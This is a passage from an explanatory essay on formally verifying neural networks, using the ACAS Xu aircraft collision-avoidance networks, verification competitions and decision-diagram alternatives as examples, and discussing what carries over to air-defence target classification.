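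The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it by a factor of 180 by removing entries where the scores changed smoothly, but it still needed over 2 GB, too much for existing certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a network of about 600,000 adjustable numbers to reproduce it. The network needed 2.4 MB and gave different advice from the table in 2% of situations, but it took 50 times as long to run.

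To save time, they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five possible previous pieces of advice. The public versions each have five inputs, six layers of 50 units and five outputs, and 13,305 adjustable numbers in total. All 45 together fit in under 3 MB.

The swap also affected a hand-written part of the system. Designers tuned the table's advice with "online costs", adjustments that the software makes to the scores during flight. One discourages the system from ending a strong turn too early. The same adjustments had much less effect on the networks, because training had widened the gap between the scores of the best and next-best options, so Julian and colleagues had to retrain the networks with the online costs included.

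In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.45 near collisions per 10,000, against 1.47 for the table, and reversed their advice slightly more often. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, tested five of the public networks and found that the networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations that needed no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those that did. Some disagreements may be harmless, such as a weak left turn in place of a strong one. But most situations need no turn, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how the networks perform in the situations that do, which matter most.

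### Proving one property

Formal verification can establish what a network does for every input in a stated range, including inputs that no tester tries. One example of a property to verify is "if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises clear of conflict". An engineer turns the first half into limits on distance, direction, heading and speed. These networks give the advisory with the lowest score, so the second half becomes the condition that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. The verification tool then searches for an input that meets the limits but breaks the condition. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

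An invented network with one input and two units shows how this works. Let d be the distance to the intruder in kilometres, and let m be the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for a turn, so that the network advises a turn whenever m is above zero:

m = 2 × max(0, 3 − d) − 5 × max(0, d − 4).

Suppose the property covers distances from 1 to 2 kilometres. Throughout that range, 3 − d is positive and d − 4 is negative, so the first unit is always on and the second always off. The formula reduces to m = 2 × (3 − d), which is never below 2. This proves the property for every distance in the range.

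If the property covers distances up to 5 kilometres, either unit may be on or off, so the tool has to split the range into cases. Above 4 kilometres only the second unit is on, and at 5 kilometres m is −5. The tool reports that distance as a counterexample.

A network with 300 units could require up to 2^300 cases, one for each activation pattern. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, avoided most of them by splitting a unit into on and off only when necessary. To prove that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" for an intruder directly ahead, their tool needed about 1,240 splits per network on average. It tested ten properties in all, including these:

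| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 | proved on all 42 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | proved on 41, out of time on 4 |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | proved on 1, failed on 35 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | out of time |
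| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | failed |

The last failure was a real error, because the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures turned out to be acceptable, because the property had described the design incorrectly. The designers wanted the system to favour its previous advice.

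Boniol and colleagues later found that four of the ten properties fail somewhere in the tables the networks were meant to copy. Katz and colleagues had checked some of these properties on only one network, so the results do not necessarily conflict. But they show that engineers can prove a property without settling whether it is the right one.

### Collisions that the proofs did not rule out

These properties concern a single piece of advice, so they do not establish that the aircraft will turn soon enough or that the next piece of advice will not undo the turn. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analyses the networks together with the motion of the aircraft.

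To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. They started from every near collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they kept only the earlier positions from which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They rounded the networks' inputs to keep the number of positions manageable. If a path led back to a point where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, the system had allowed an encounter to end in a near collision.

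They usually found such a path in less than a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, failed in the same encounters. In one encounter, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. A longer range might have prevented that. Another encounter is more worrying, because the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path and the system turned it back.

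A third encounter probably involved the way the software represents angles. The direction straight behind the aircraft is both −180 and +180 degrees, so a small movement can make the input jump from one end of its range to the other. Seconds before the near collision, the input jumped this way as the software's advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right".

The rounded version was safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or about 680 to 820 miles per hour. The proof took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, Bak and Tran found another near collision.

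Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, 1.5 million random encounters produced about 17 near collisions on average. When their altitudes were converging, the average was 0.07, so a tester would need about 21 million encounters to expect one.

Bak and Tran tested an early prototype, but Boniol and colleagues report that the operational system uses certified tables. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so some of the near collisions may come from the original design rather than the compression.

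The proofs by Katz and colleagues are still valid, but a network can satisfy them and guide an aircraft into a collision. This supports Perrow's view that safety depends on how the parts work together. It also shows that engineers can sometimes analyse the whole system, which may reveal faults that simulation and checks of the separate parts would both miss.

The software around a network can complicate such a proof. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes a car in which other software calculates the acceleration from the network's three outputs, so the proof had to include that calculation too.

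### How large a network the tools can check

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 13 tools competed in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

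The ACAS Xu networks are now easy to verify. The ten properties require 186 separate checks, because four of them apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one each. In 2026, three tools completed every check within a limit of about two minutes per check, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. Some of these checks originally took days.

Image networks are harder to verify. On two image networks with 2.5 million to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 80% of 200 questions within 100 seconds each. The tool's developers had proposed these questions and left out the ones that a simpler version of their method could prove. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. Most questions about image networks are only about whether small changes to a given picture can change the network's answer.

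Training a network to be easier to verify can make it less accurate. One network in the competition classified 57% of ordinary test images correctly. For 35% of the images, a tool could prove that the network's answer would stay correct if each pixel's brightness changed by up to about 3%.

Tools that analyse a network together with a moving vehicle still handle much smaller controllers. The test problems in *Closing the Loop* (2026) include networks with two or three layers of 20 to 100 units.

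The tools can also be wrong. In 2026, eight of the 13, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that other software can check.

### What carries over to weapons

Collision avoidance suits formal verification because it has few inputs and a clear definition of failure: two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other.

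The invented missile classifier also has few inputs, and engineers can state some of its properties just as clearly. One is that a valid IFF reply should always prevent the class "anti-radiation missile". For the five-weight formula, an engineer can check this by hand. Speed and angle of descent raise the sum z, while heading error lowers it. With a valid reply, speeds up to 800 metres per second and descents up to 40 degrees, the highest value is therefore

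z = −6 + 12 + 8 − 0 − 6 = 8.

That gives a score above 0.99, so the property fails. The check finds the error on track D without anyone having to think of a friendly aircraft in a fast, steep dive. For a small neural network with the same inputs, a verification tool could probably check this property in seconds.

Above all, an army needs the battery never to fire at a friendly aircraft. Engineers cannot state that property in terms of the four readings, because a friendly jet with a failed IFF set can produce the same readings as a missile.

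The difficulty is greater with radar or camera images. Nobody can specify limits on pixel values that cover every image of a hostile vehicle and exclude every friendly one. An engineer could prove that slight changes to one image of a tank do not change how the network classifies it, but the proof would not cover the same tank from another angle or under a camouflage net.

A second network can partly solve this problem by generating the images. One set of competition questions concerns a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. The generator produces each image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, so the verification tool has to handle four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Engineers could do the same with a vehicle's distance and angle, but the proof would cover only images that the generator can produce,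 which would exclude camouflage nets if it had never been trained to draw them.

Analysing the whole weapon would also require a model of the enemy. Bak and Tran assumed that the intruder flew straight, and they note that a faster intruder manoeuvring to cause a collision can clearly defeat the system. An air-defence battery has to expect such opponents.

### Readable models and explicit code

Engineers who want to avoid both tangled rules and opaque networks can, for example, fit a small, readable model to the data. Julian and colleagues tried decision trees, which compare one input at a time with a threshold, as the invented rules do. Even trees of up to 100 MB gave different advice from the table in over 6% of situations, three times the error rate of the 2.4 MB network. A tree that large would also be hard to read.

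For a simpler task, a readable model such as the five-weight formula may be enough. Engineers can also describe a network with a readable model and then prove how closely the two agree. In the taxiing example, researchers approximated the controller with simple linear formulas, each with a margin of error. Nine tools in the 2026 competition proved that the network stayed within the margin in 59 of 60 cases and found a counterexample in the other.

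Boniol and colleagues returned to explicit logic by converting each ACAS Xu table into a decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches share the same code. The diagrams give exactly the same advice as the tables.

| Form of one ACAS Xu table | Size | Same advice as the table |
|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | yes |
| Nine small networks | 0.5 MB | not always |
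| Networks with a safety net | at least 65 MB | yes |
| Decision diagram | 1.8 to 2.8 MB | yes |

A safety net keeps parts of the original table for regions where the network is unreliable. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a design in which a verification tool compares the network with the table in each region. Table sizes from Boniol and colleagues suggest that most of the storage saved by the networks can be lost once the combined system has to match the table exactly.

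A program generated from the diagrams has about 1.5 million lines of C, five times as many as Tesla removed from its driving software. Reading it line by line would be impractical, but a computer checked its output against every entry in the tables, which have about 90 million entries each. On a desktop computer, it also ran faster on average than the networks. Its main weakness is that it stores only the best advice, not the scores ACAS Xu needs to deal with several intruders at once.

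This approach works because the tables already give the right answer for every situation. A missile battery has no such table, so engineers would first have to decide how to classify each combination of readings.

Artificial intelligence can write demanding explicit software at close to the best standard in a specialised field, which could make explicit software much cheaper to write. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write a verification tool called Vibecheck in two months. It came second of 13 in the 2026 competition, behind a tool that several universities had developed over years. In the main part of the competition, it settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers.

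That weakens one of the main arguments for trained functions, that people cannot write and maintain enough rules. If writing code becomes easy, engineers can rewrite a whole rule set after an accident instead of adding another exception, and use AI to help prove that the new version keeps the most important properties. Vibecheck supports only the first half of this idea, because its good record comes from testing rather than from a proof that its code is correct.

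AI-written code would still need a specification. Engineers could prove that a valid IFF reply always protects an aircraft, or that no launcher fires while on standby, but a proof would not give them a definition of "hostile" that works when the IFF reply is missing. For that part of the task, they might still prefer a trained function, surrounded by proved code that enforces the rules they can state exactly.
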